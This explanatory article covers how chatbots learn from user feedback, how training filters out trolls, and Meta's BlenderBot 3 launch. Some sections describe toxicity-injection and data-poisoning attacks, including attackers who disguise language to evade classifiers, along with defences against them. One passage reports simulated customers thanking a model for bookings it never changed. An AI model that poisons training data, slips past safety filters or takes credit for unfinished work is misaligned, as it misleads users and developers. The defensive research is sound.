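Each L measures how badly the model predicts one kind of data. For replies and comments, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives, among a set of candidates, to what the person actually wrote. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3. The λs set how much each task counts. Hancock and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and chose λ₂ between 0.5 and 1.5 for each experiment. The satisfaction classifier has its own weights, but the same network predicts both replies and comments, with a marker to tell them apart, so training on comments can improve its replies.

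Like the models in the LIGHT game, this chatbot picked its replies from a fixed set, in this case 127,712 lines that crowdworkers had written to each other.

### One conversation through the loop

In one published conversation, a worker asked whether the bot preferred the beach or the woods for a picnic. The bot replied that it was going to the doctor about its knees. The worker objected that this didn't make sense. The worker's estimated satisfaction fell below 0.5, and the bot asked what it could have said. The worker answered, "you could have chose the beach or woods to previous question".

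That sentence would be a strange reply to a question about picnics, but to predict it, the model has to connect the question with beaches and woods. This should help it rank "I love the beach" above a line about knees.

The worker then asked whether the bot travelled, and it replied that it wanted to go to Paris and make clothes. The worker wrote, "wow that's interesting. i've never been to paris". This time the bot continued the conversation, so the program had classified the worker as satisfied and saved the worker's reply as a line to imitate when someone talks about going to Paris.

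The classifier also made mistakes. Another worker asked how old the bot's children were, and it talked about air conditioning. The worker complained, "that has nothing to do with what i said", but the bot went on to describe how it straightened its hair. Because the classifier missed the complaint, it became a line for the bot to imitate. Such errors probably did little damage, because deliberately including the responses the classifier had judged dissatisfied lowered accuracy by only about a point.

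### How much the self-feeding chatbot gained

The researchers measured how often the model could pick a person's actual reply out of 20 candidates.

| Training examples from human conversations | No self-feeding | With 60,000 imitated responses | With 60,000 comments | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.3% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 39.7% |
| 131,000 | 44.7% | 45.0% | 45.8% | 46.3% |

Comments improved the bot more than the same number of responses to imitate. Training on 20,000 human examples and 20,000 comments gave 35.0% accuracy, almost as high as training on the same examples and 60,000 imitated responses. Hancock and colleagues point out that each comment addresses a mistake, while the imitated responses come from conversations that were already going well. They also tried training the bot on those of its own replies that seemed to satisfy users, but this reduced accuracy from 30.3%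 to 22.7%.

The gain was small once the bot had plenty of human conversations to learn from, and it came on an easy test, in which the bot chose among only 20 candidate replies. A deployed bot has to choose among many thousands. When the researchers offered 10,000 candidates, the best model picked the person's actual reply 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% without self-feeding. Many of the other candidates may also have been acceptable, in which case these figures understate how good the bot's replies were.

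All the users were crowdworkers in a simulated deployment, so they had a reason to answer when the bot asked what it should have said. In a sample of 200 answers, more than half could have served as the bot's replies word for word. Ordinary users might give less helpful answers or just leave.

### Comments, ratings and corrections

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues compared comments with other kinds of feedback. They used chatbots that search the internet, mainly BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, both from Meta. These bots write a search query, read the results and compose a reply, so a bad reply can have several causes. If someone asks for child-friendly resorts in Nassau and gets a hotel in Florida, the bot may have searched for the wrong thing, or found the right page and ignored it.

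Crowdworkers rated each of the chatbot's replies as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, they wrote a comment and chose what had gone wrong. If they blamed the search, they wrote a better query. If they blamed how the bot had used the results, they picked out the relevant passage. If they chose neither, they wrote a better reply. The bot then used the correction, so the conversation could continue. The researchers collected more than 210,000 messages in over 14,000 conversations.

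Other crowdworkers then talked to the retrained bots and judged their replies. The table shows the percentage they considered good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Ratings | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Better replies written by workers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to each part of the system | 42.0% | 56.7% |

The two bots learned from users' comments by predicting them, as the self-feeding chatbot did. In these two bots, users' ratings trained a reward model, which chose the best of several finished replies. Neither comments nor ratings were consistently better for the two bots. Corrections to the bots' separate parts gave the best results, probably because they showed exactly which part to change.

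Corrections worked best in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but they also took the most work. The researchers paid their workers, and they warn that ordinary users might talk to a bot less if it kept asking for detailed feedback. They suggest that ratings or natural comments may suit a public release better.

### Director: scoring each word

A reward model that chooses among finished replies can't help if they are all bad. Director, which Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, introduced, uses good and bad examples while it is still writing. It is a language model with two outputs. One gives the usual probability of each possible next word, and the other estimates how likely the text is to be of the good kind if that word comes next. Director multiplies them:

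P(word) = P(next word) × P(good)^γ ÷ Z

The number γ sets how much quality counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If γ is 0, Director behaves like an ordinary language model.

Suppose a user has been talking about watermelons, and the reply so far is "I really like". These numbers are invented, with γ set to 1:

| Next word | Language model | Quality | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
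| football | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 15% |
| fruit | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 62% |
| melons | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 23% |

The language model alone would most likely have changed the subject to football. Director picks "fruit", which is less probable but has a much higher quality score.

Director needs only labelled text to learn the quality scores. If a whole reply is labelled bad, every word in it counts as a bad example, including harmless ones such as "the". Harmless words also appear in many good replies, so the model can learn that they are rarely the problem. The language model and the quality scorer share most of one network, and training minimises the language model's usual loss plus γ times the loss on the quality labels.

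Arora and colleagues gave Director toxic messages and used a safety classifier to judge its replies. The classifier rated 90% of them safe, compared with 61% for the ordinary model. Human judges, who rated 150 replies from each model, were stricter. They considered 107 of Director's replies safe, about twice the ordinary model's 54, but more than a quarter of Director's were still unsafe. Director took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary model and 2 to 4 seconds for two rival methods that also guide the choice of each word. The training labels came from existing datasets, so this experiment doesn't show how well Director would work with feedback from users.

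Xu and colleagues tested Director with their crowdworkers' feedback. Using only ratings, it raised the share of good replies to 37.8% for BlenderBot 2 and 55.5% for SeeKeR, slightly more than choosing among finished replies did. Adding corrections to each part raised the shares to 47.0% and 59.1%, the best result for each bot.

### Turning bad replies into good ones

When Meta released BlenderBot 3, users gave a thumbs up or down to only 5% to 6% of its replies. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) asked in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* how much a developer could do with a few ratings and many comments. They took Xu and colleagues' data, kept the comments, and hid the ratings and corrections for 80% of the replies.

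A system called Juicer trains a satisfaction classifier on the remaining ratings and uses it to label the other replies. It also trains a reply corrector, a model that uses the conversation, the bad reply and the user's comment to write a better reply. In one example, the bot abruptly changes the subject and the user suggests going back to fruit, "perhaps fruit drinks". In a suitable correction, the bot says that it likes watermelons too and that they taste great in drinks.

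The corrector writes 60 versions of each reply, and the classifier picks the best or rejects them all. Comments such as "You are talking nonsense!" contain little that the corrector can use, so Juicer leaves out the roughly 38% of cases where the comment seems unlikely to help. Finally, the researchers retrain the chatbot on the good replies and the corrections.

Crowdworkers considered 33.2% of BlenderBot 2's replies good before this training and 41.9% after it. Training on the remaining human corrections alone gave 39.4%, so the rest of Juicer added only 2.5 points. The average rating for a whole conversation stayed about the same, at 3.06 out of 5 compared with 3.09. Adding Director raised the share of good replies to 45.5% and the rating to 3.34, close to the 47.0% and 3.38 of the best system that used all the labels.

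The classifier's results show that the method depends heavily on paid users. On the crowdworkers' conversations, it distinguished good replies from bad ones with about 75% accuracy when it read only the conversation and the reply, and about 95% when it also read the user's next message. Shi and colleagues then tested it on 923 replies from BlenderBot 3's conversations with organic users, where its accuracy was 56.6% without the next message and 59.7% with it, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

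The crowdworkers had to explain every bad reply, so their next message showed that the reply was bad, but organic users often don't explain. The classifier had never trained on organic conversations. Doing so might have helped, but not when users wrote no complaint for it to detect. Shi and colleagues also assumed that users meant well, which excludes false feedback from trolls.

### Written feedback in 2025 and 2026

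Newer language models can often rewrite a reply after reading a comment, without a specially trained corrector. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applies this to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. A Llama model writes improved replies guided by what users said next, and is then trained on them. The comments came from ordinary users, which makes this closer to a public release than any of the training experiments above. But the users were complaining about a GPT model's replies rather than the Llama model's, and the researchers left those GPT replies out of the training data. For mathematics, the researchers simulated the users.

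It is even possible to skip the rewriting. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who complains, "I said YES or NO only." The model calculates the probability of each word in its original reply twice, once with the complaint in view and once without it. The training signal is the difference between the logarithms:

log P(word, given the complaint) − log P(word)

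If the reply began with "Well" and the complaint lowers that word's probability from 0.4 to 0.004, the signal is about −4.6. Training then makes "Well" less likely the next time someone asks for yes or no. Words whose probability doesn't change get a signal of zero. The model can therefore learn from the complaint which words to change, whereas a thumbs down applies to the whole reply.

Forward prediction has also returned. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve problems and to predict critiques of its answers. Before training, it solved 5.8% of puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Ordinary training, which rewards correct answers, raised this to 37.3%, and adding critique prediction raised it to 88.0%. The model rarely got a reward at first because it solved so few puzzles, but it could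 learn something from a critique of every failure. The improvement was smaller on one set of competition mathematics problems, from 52.6% to 56.7%.

A larger language model wrote those critiques, which is common in this research. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.1 reviews short stories by a much smaller model. A model can write comments of any length on every attempt, so these experiments show what good written feedback can do, but not how often the public would provide it. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained to follow critiques may follow incorrect ones.

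A chatbot can learn the wrong lesson from an honest comment if the comment is misread. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's shopping tasks that had been judged successful. The shoppers were simulated, and another model judged success from their reactions. One shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5, and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. Three of five models trained with this judge almost stopped buying anything after learning from one to three such misjudged failures on the first night.

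Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five models trained with this judge did nearly as well as models that learned from the true results, but they got worse over the following weeks because they had so few examples to learn from. In a customer service test, the customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking or order. The new judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted as successes were failures, because the customers had sincerely thanked the model for work it hadn't done.

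## How can training filter out trolls?

A user may rate a rude reply as fine by accident, or because they want the bot to be rude. Accidental errors partly cancel out, but a troll's false ratings all push the model the same way. That consistency also makes trolls easier to catch, because a developer who can't tell whether one rating is a lie can look at the same person's other ratings.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this idea at Meta with a benchmark called SafetyMix.

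### SafetyMix

In SafetyMix, a safety classifier learns from users who label messages as safe or unsafe. The users are simulated, but crowdworkers wrote the 30,000 messages, a tenth of which are unsafe. For half of the messages, the workers tried to write something that a classifier would get wrong, such as a threat without swear words. Each run trains on about 200 messages, roughly ten per user.

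Half the users are helpers, who label everything correctly. The other half are trolls, all of the same type. An ordinary troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time, and a master troll does the same with the difficult messages. A safe troll calls everything safe, and an unsafe troll calls everything unsafe. A gaslight troll sends only difficult, unsafe messages and calls them all safe. A lazy troll, who is careless rather than malicious, labels 80% of messages at random, so about 40% of their labels are wrong.

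Ju and colleagues then test the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 900 of which are safe. A classifier that called every message safe would be right 90% of the time, so they calculate the error rate separately for safe and unsafe messages and average the two. This gives such a classifier an error rate of 50%.

### Checking single labels and whole users

All but one of the researchers' filters start with cross-validation. The researchers split the labels into several parts, train a model on all but one part, and have it predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeat this until every label has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The predictions are useful because most labels are right. Even if half the users are ordinary trolls, about 40% of the labels are wrong.

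The simplest filters check one label at a time. If the model's prediction differs from a label, the researchers either discard the example or flip the label. A gentler method, soft bootstrapping, works without cross-validation and trains the classifier on a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own current prediction. For example, if a user labels a message unsafe, the classifier predicts a 20% chance that it is, and the user's label has a weight of 0.8, the training target is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 84%.

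User-level filters measure the share of each person's labels that differ from the model's predictions. If that share is above a threshold, the researchers discard everything that person labelled. They also tried a combined filter, which discards the worst users and then any remaining labels that differ from the model's predictions.

Their last method, Soft PURR, gives each label a score:

score = α × f(label) + (1 − α) × average f of the same user's other labels

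Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, and α sets how much the label itself counts compared with the user's record. Soft PURR discards labels with low scores, so it can keep an odd label from a reliable user but discard the same label from an unreliable one.

| Error rate | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Safe trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
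| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Flip single labels | 6% | 23% | 18% | 11% | 29% |
| Discard single labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 16% | 19% | 21% |
| Discard users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Discard users, then labels | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

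The combination was the best filter, or tied for best, against every type of troll except gaslight trolls. Against ordinary trolls, it undid most of the damage. Almost half of the labels it discarded were good, but on this test losing good labels did much less harm than keeping bad ones. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

Ju and colleagues conclude that user-level methods work best, but discarding users was never better on its own than discarding single labels. They think this is because discarding users is too severe, as even a troll gives some correct labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because against ordinary trolls the two methods caught about the same share of the bad examples (69% and 68%), and discarding users threw away fewer good ones. Each run had only about 20 users, so part of the difference may be chance.

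### Three users with ten labels each

SafetyMix includes no honest users who disagree with the majority, so its results don't show how filtering affects them. In an invented example, Grace, Amir and Doug label ten messages each.

Grace labels all ten messages correctly. The model disagrees with her once, because it mistakes a veiled threat for a friendly remark. Amir sincerely marks four jokes about Muslims as unsafe. The model disagrees with him on all four, because it has learned the view of most other users, who consider such jokes harmless. Doug is a troll who gives eight false labels, and the model disagrees with seven of them.

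For Soft PURR, suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a probability of 0.2 to each label it disagrees with and 0.9 to the others. Amir's other nine labels average 0.67, so each of his labels on the jokes scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.43. Doug's seven suspicious labels score 0.32 each, and Grace's label on the threat scores 0.55.

| Method | Labels kept | False labels kept | Amir's view of the jokes |
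|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30 | 8 | Kept |
| Flip single labels | 30 | 6 | Reversed |
| Discard single labels | 18 | 1 | Lost |
| Discard users above 50% disagreement | 20 | 0 | Kept |
| Discard users above 30% disagreement | 10 | 0 | Lost |
| Discard users above 50%, then single labels | 15 | 0 | Lost |
| Soft PURR, discarding scores below 0.4 | 23 | 1 | Kept |

Flipping labels hurts Amir most, because the classifier learns from his flipped labels that the jokes are safe. Discarding single labels removes his opinion and Grace's label on the threat, which was probably the most useful of the 30. The combination that did best on SafetyMix also removes both.

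A user-level filter can protect a dissenter like Amir, because his six uncontroversial labels count in his favour. But this protection depends on the threshold and on what he labels. If the developer lowers the threshold from 50% to 30%, or raises Soft PURR's cutoff from 0.4 to 0.5, the filter removes Amir's view. If he labelled only jokes about Muslims, the model would disagree with him even more often than it does with Doug. The filter also couldn't distinguish Amir from a troll who lied only four times in ten.

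Excluding people can change what a model learns about harm. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Answering inconsistently is different from dissenting, and removing these annotators may well have improved the data. But a developer who removes them is also deciding what counts as harmful in those cases.

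### Why gaslight trolls are hard to catch

Most of the filters made the classifier worse when the trolls were gaslighters. For example, a gaslighter might write "I hope your next flight is your last" and label it safe. A model can detect the false label only if it can recognize the message as a threat. The helpers in this test mostly supply easier messages, so the model has few examples to learn this from. Its predictions therefore tend to match the troll's labels, which makes the troll appear reliable.

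Ju and colleagues suspect that this lack of correctly labelled difficult messages is part of the problem, but it doesn't explain the worst result in the table. Discarding users removed 63% of the gaslighters' examples and no good ones. Removing only false labels should have lowered the error rate, but it rose from 21% to 38%.

A classifier trained on other people's data may do better, because the trolls haven't influenced it. Ju and colleagues tested one on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, to see whether it could find the ones that crowdworkers considered bad responses. It was more accurate when it also considered the sender's other messages. This supports judging people by their record, but the users hadn't labeled these messages, so the test doesn't show whether the method can catch false labels.

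### Reliability scores for newer models

Recent methods often give people's judgements different weights instead of discarding some of them. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used data in which several annotators had compared the same pair of replies. Their method, RGPO, estimates which reply is better and how often each annotator picks the better one, then uses the annotators' estimated accuracy to improve its estimates of which reply is better. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

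Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. With one setting of the formula, a unanimous verdict gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. Ordinary training would give both the same weight.

The gains were modest. Adding RGPO to the training method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% in a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell slightly with RGPO, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Huang and colleagues did not test RGPO against deliberate trolls.

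Their results also show a weakness that would matter for a public chatbot. Some annotators got very low reliability scores mainly because they had labelled too few examples for a good estimate. Many people rate one or two replies and never return, so a user-level filter has little data on them. A banned troll who opens a new account also starts with an empty record.

RGPO also classified many more comparisons as ties, 29% instead of 12% in one dataset, and left them out of training. This is sensible if the annotators were confused, but if they disagreed because they have different values, as Amir and the majority do, the model learns nothing from either side.

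A troll who lies reliably is also a source of information, because a developer can reverse what they say. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each person a trust value that training can make negative. The model predicts that a person will prefer option A to option B with this probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−trust × difference in quality))

If A is better by 2 points, a person with a trust value of 1 should choose it 88% of the time. A person with a value of 0 should choose it half the time, and a person with a value of −1 only 12% of the time, so a vote for B from that last person is evidence that A is better.

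The method can go badly wrong if most people are unreliable, because the data fit equally well if the trolls are honest, the helpers are lying and every quality score has the opposite sign. Choosing the wrong interpretation would reverse Amir's honest labels, which is even worse than discarding them. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable people outnumber adversarial ones. When this held, the method chose the right interpretation in about 99% of their synthetic tests. They then applied it to simulated control tasks, not to language models.

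### When attackers adapt

SafetyMix's trolls never change their behaviour to get past a filter, but *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) studied attackers who do. The researchers simulated chatbots that were retrained in batches to imitate their users. Automated attackers were active in 30% of the conversations, and other chatbots played the ordinary users.

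Researchers tested defences that rely on a toxicity classifier. One removes toxic examples before training. Another does this and also screens the bot's replies. A third labels each training example as toxic or clean, then prompts the trained bot for clean replies. The table shows how often a small chatbot based on the language model BART gave a toxic reply to a toxic message.

| Defence | Attacker who ignores the defence | Attacker who adapts |
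|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Filter before training | 5.9% | 36.7% |
| Filter before training, using Google's Perspective classifier | 10.9% | 31.0% |
| Mark toxic examples in training | 6.6% | 33.5% |
| Filter before training and on replies | 5.4% | 18.2% |

All the defences worked well until the attackers disguised their language to evade the classifiers. Screening at both stages remained the best protection. A version of the first BlenderBot was more resistant. It gave toxic replies to 13.7% of toxic messages under the same defence and against an adapting attacker. Weeks and colleagues suspect that its training on empathetic, engaging conversations helped.

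Attackers may get past a filter without a disguise if they are abusive in a way the developer hasn't anticipated. When the researchers trained a classifier only on insults, it caught 70% of the toxic examples aimed at the BART chatbot, compared with 97% for one trained on several kinds of abuse.

Weeks and colleagues did not model individual users, so they couldn't test whether looking at each user's whole record would have helped. I expect it would catch an attacker who carelessly fails to disguise some messages, but not one whose messages all look harmless.

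Some of the same researchers later developed a stronger defence, described in *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, on conversations of which 30% were toxic. The model then gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic messages, compared with 8.8% after training on clean data. Discarding the examples flagged by their best classifier reduced the rate only to 28.2%.

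Optimus keeps the provocative message and replaces the toxic reply. Using a canned apology as the replacement lowered the rate to 0.9%. This probably works better than deletion because it trains the model to answer provocations, whereas deletion leaves fewer examples of them. A further round of training, which makes the replacement more likely and the toxic reply less likely, reduced the rate to 0.2%.

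The classifier still matters. With OpenAI's moderation tool and replacement replies written by another model, the final rate was 15.4%. But Optimus worked well against attackers who adapted. When Cheruvu and colleagues repeated the earlier attack on the BART chatbot, it gave toxic replies to 0.6% of toxic messages with Optimus, compared with 18.1% when filters were used at both stages.

Replacing toxic replies doesn't help when the harmful data isn't toxic. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied harmless-looking contributions that make a model more likely to leak other users' data. They tested four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and 50 such examples were enough to multiply the leakage. The best filter had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means it finds every bad example and flags no good ones.

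False ratings can be just as hard to spot, since a thumbs up contains no suspicious words. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one user's ratings could change a model's answers to everyone, and that adding more honest ratings did little to reduce the effect.

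## How did BlenderBot 3 work, and what happened at its launch?

On 5 August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website and placed ads inviting people to talk to it. The bot was based on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that Meta had trained on roughly 180 billion words and word fragments of existing text, including Reddit discussions. Before the launch, Shuster and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 4 million examples from research datasets.

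Those examples covered conversation and the small tasks that come before a reply, such as writing a search query. One network performs all the tasks, and a code in its input indicates which one to do. Crowdworkers wrote most of the conversations, but some came from players of the LIGHT game, so members of the public had contributed a little to BlenderBot 3 before its launch.

### One message through the system

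Suppose a user has mentioned her young son, and the bot has saved a note about him. She then writes, "We're going to Coney Island on Saturday. What should we ride?" The outputs in this example are invented.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Choose whether to search | Her latest message | "do search" |
| Choose whether to use a memory | Her latest message and the saved notes | "access memory" |
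| Write a query | The whole conversation | "coney island rides" |
| Search the web with the search engine Mojeek | The query | Several pages |
| Pick out a passage | The conversation and the pages | A sentence about a roller coaster |
| Recall a note | The conversation and the saved notes | "I have a young son." |
| Write the reply | The conversation, the passage and the note | "Try the Cyclone, if your son is tall enough!" |
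| Save a new note | Her latest message | "I am going to Coney Island." |

If BlenderBot 3 neither searches nor uses a memory, it picks out something already mentioned in the conversation, such as Coney Island, and bases its reply on that. If the user's message contains nothing worth saving, the model outputs "no persona" instead of a note.

Shuster and colleagues trained the model to copy the passage word for word from the search results so it would make up fewer facts. It could still misunderstand what it copied. In one published conversation, the bot mentioned the Thunderbolt, a Coney Island roller coaster. According to the Wikipedia text it had found, the ride stopped running in 1982 and stood until it was demolished in 2000.

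Crowdworkers gave BlenderBot 3 tasks that involved searching and rated 64.8% of its replies good, compared with 33.2% for BlenderBot 2. Searching also kept it up to date. On questions about the news of July 2022, evaluators judged BlenderBot 3 more current than OpenAI's InstructGPT in 82% of comparisons, but crowdworkers found InstructGPT more sensible in 57%.

### The protections

A safety classifier checked each user message before the bot answered it, and each reply before the user saw it. The classifier used the conversation so far as well as the new message, so it could in principle have caught a reply like Tay's "it was made up" about the Holocaust. A list of suspect words provided a second check.

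If either check flagged a message, the bot changed the subject. It also had canned responses for self-harm and for medical topics such as covid. Changing the subject kept the bot out of some ugly conversations, but the switch could be as puzzling as Zo's refusals. In *You can turn Meta’s chatbot against Mark Zuckerberg*, Robertson describes the bot changing the subject after she mentioned that Amazon owns the streaming platform Twitch.

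Meta limited access to adults in the United States who accepted its terms. They had to tick a box, quoted in Inverse, acknowledging that the bot was for research and entertainment and was likely to make untrue or offensive statements. They also pledged to report such statements and not to provoke them on purpose. Another warning, quoted in Uproxx's *Did Meta learn nothing from the failed Tay experiment?*, advised people not to rely on the bot for facts, including medical, legal and financial advice.

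The chat page had another box, ticked by default, that let Meta share the anonymised conversation with researchers. Users could untick it if they didn't want Meta to record the conversation.

Users could give any reply a thumbs up or down. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons: off topic or ignoring the user, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam or ads, and other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

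### The first week

Journalists got offensive and false replies from the bot within a weekend. Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal posted screenshots in which it claimed that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich", as Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*. Silicon Republic's *Meta’s new AI chatbot thinks Trump is still US president* quotes a conversation in which the bot said Trump would remain in office even after a second term that ended in 2024. When the technology blogger John Gruber (2022) asked who had won the 2020 election, the bot answered that Trump had, "but only because of voter fraud".

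Most of the jokes were about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The bot told a Business Insider reporter that he was "too creepy and manipulative". When she reworded the question slightly, it called him "a great guy", according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's new AI chatbot will not stop owning Mark Zuckerberg*. Geo News (2022) reported that the bot told the BBC his company "exploits people for money and he doesn't care". But when Robertson asked directly whether Zuckerberg was exploiting people, it changed the subject. The filters evidently blocked Robertson's question but not the accusation the bot made to the BBC.

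Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, responded on 8 August in a note added to Shuster and colleagues' launch announcement. She wrote that some of the replies were painful to see, but that public demos were needed to build robust chatbots. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of the participants had given feedback on 260,000 of the bot's messages, flagging 0.11% as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic.

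If the 0.11% refers to all 260,000 messages, users flagged about 286 as inappropriate. That is more informative than the 0.16% Meta announced at launch, which represented about 15 complaints in 9,197 messages. But both figures count only complaints, and many bad replies may have drawn none. Someone who believes Trump won in 2020 has no reason to flag a reply that agrees, and someone who enjoys an insult to Zuckerberg may give it a thumbs up. Even a user who objected to the election claim might have chosen "nonsensical or incorrect", which would keep it out of the 0.11%.

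### Was it learning from these conversations?

Meta almost certainly did not update the bot's weights that week. Shuster and colleagues had said at launch that Meta would train on conversations later, in batches, and that nobody should deploy a model trained on them before studying how the training affected its safety. Pineau also wrote that Meta "will use" the 70,000 conversations to improve the bot. Xu and colleagues eventually did this with BlenderBot 3x, using conversations collected up to 17 November in their experiments.

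Many journalists nevertheless assumed that BlenderBot 3 was learning from the public. Popular Science stated this as fact in its headline, *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation*. Euronews (2022) described the chatbot as learning to weed out trolls, although Meta intended its methods for detecting trolls to filter data for later training.

Meta was partly responsible for the confusion. Its announcement cited early experiments in which the model became better and safer "as more people interact" with it, which sounds a lot like Microsoft's promise that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with her. The announcement also presented Director, which scores each possible next word for quality, as part of Meta's approach, but according to the technical report, the released version didn't use Director yet.

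### Where the remarks could have come from

A bot with fixed weights can still make offensive remarks because of what it learned in training. An article in The Conversation described the replies about Zuckerberg as unsurprising from a network trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. Meta's own tests support this explanation. When the researchers switched off the model's filters and gave it a set of hateful messages, a safety classifier flagged 42.6% of its replies as offensive. The figure was 69.8% for OPT-175B before fine-tuning and 6.5% for the much smaller first BlenderBot. So BlenderBot 3 got much of this tendency from its base model, and fine-tuning reduced it but did not remove it.

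Training data probably also explains some of the election claims. Much of the text dated from 2020 or earlier, when Trump was president, and a model that doesn't search for the answer may repeat what was true then. Old text doesn't explain the reply Gruber got, which mentions voter fraud. In that reply, the bot said Trump had won because of fraud, whereas his supporters claimed that fraud had cost him the election. A troll spreading propaganda is unlikely to have taught it that. It seems more likely that the bot combined phrases that often appear together, as Tay may have done with Ricky Gervais and Hitler.

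The bot could also have taken a claim from a web page it had just found. Users could check this by clicking on a reply, which opened a page showing any search terms and saved notes behind it. Hearing doesn't report what that page showed for the replies about Jews or the election, so those replies could have come from either the web or the model's weights.

Robertson did look at the page, and her article has the best evidence about the Zuckerberg remarks. In one browser session, the bot called him and Facebook unethical. In another, opened separately to clear its memory, it said it respected him as an entrepreneur and philanthropist. The bot could give both answers without being retrained because it picked each word partly at random from the most likely candidates, and one early word can change the direction of an answer. It also saved its own stated opinions along with the user's, and these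 could influence later replies.

Later in the chat, the second bot also began criticizing Zuckerberg and said it wouldn't trust him with the presidency. The page behind that reply contained a note that the user was "interested in the ethics of Mark Zuckerberg". Her questions had therefore affected what the bot told her, but through a note in her own session, so a new visitor to the site would have started without it.

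### The comparison with Tay

Uproxx asked whether Meta had learned nothing from Tay, and Inverse warned that trolls could taint a bot that learns from the public. This coverage was misleading, because a troll who abused BlenderBot 3 all weekend could change only his own conversation. It also relied on the common but still unproven story that Twitter users had taught Tay to be racist.

At both launches, the bot could produce offensive sentences from material it already contained, and the company's filters missed some of them. But Meta had prepared far better. It warned users in advance, kept the conversations on its own website instead of posting them on Twitter, and gave people a way to report bad replies. After Tay, Miller and colleagues had asked developers to test in a controlled setting first and to be open about what they didn't know, and Meta did a fair amount of both.

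### Was the public release justified?

Meta released BlenderBot 3 mainly because paid conversations differ from real ones. Crowdworkers talk about what they are told to, while members of the public choose their own subjects and try things no researcher has thought of. Paying for conversations also becomes expensive at scale. Shuster and colleagues wanted to share the data so that other researchers could work on safety too, since companies with popular chatbots usually kept theirs private. They let anyone download the two smaller versions of the model and gave researchers access to the largest on request.

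This is a good argument for collecting ordinary conversations, but a weaker defence of the replies that made the news, because Meta didn't need 70,000 conversations to find them. Horwitz found several in a weekend, and a few paid testers told to ask about elections and Jews would probably have found them before the launch.

Gruber was astonished that Meta left the bot online while people were reporting its election lies and antisemitic tropes. Because its weights were fixed, trolls couldn't make it worse by talking to it, so taking it down was less urgent than for a bot that learned live. But it also wouldn't get better by itself, and each day it could give more people false answers about who was president. Meta's warnings reached everyone who used the site, but not the many people who saw only a screenshot.

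Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, thought it fair enough to test a flawed chatbot in public before building a product from it. He objected to Meta limiting the chatbot to the United States, which locked him out in Berlin. The restriction probably spared Meta legal trouble in countries such as Germany, which is far less tolerant of Holocaust denial, but he worried that later versions would have an American bias if only Americans helped improve them.

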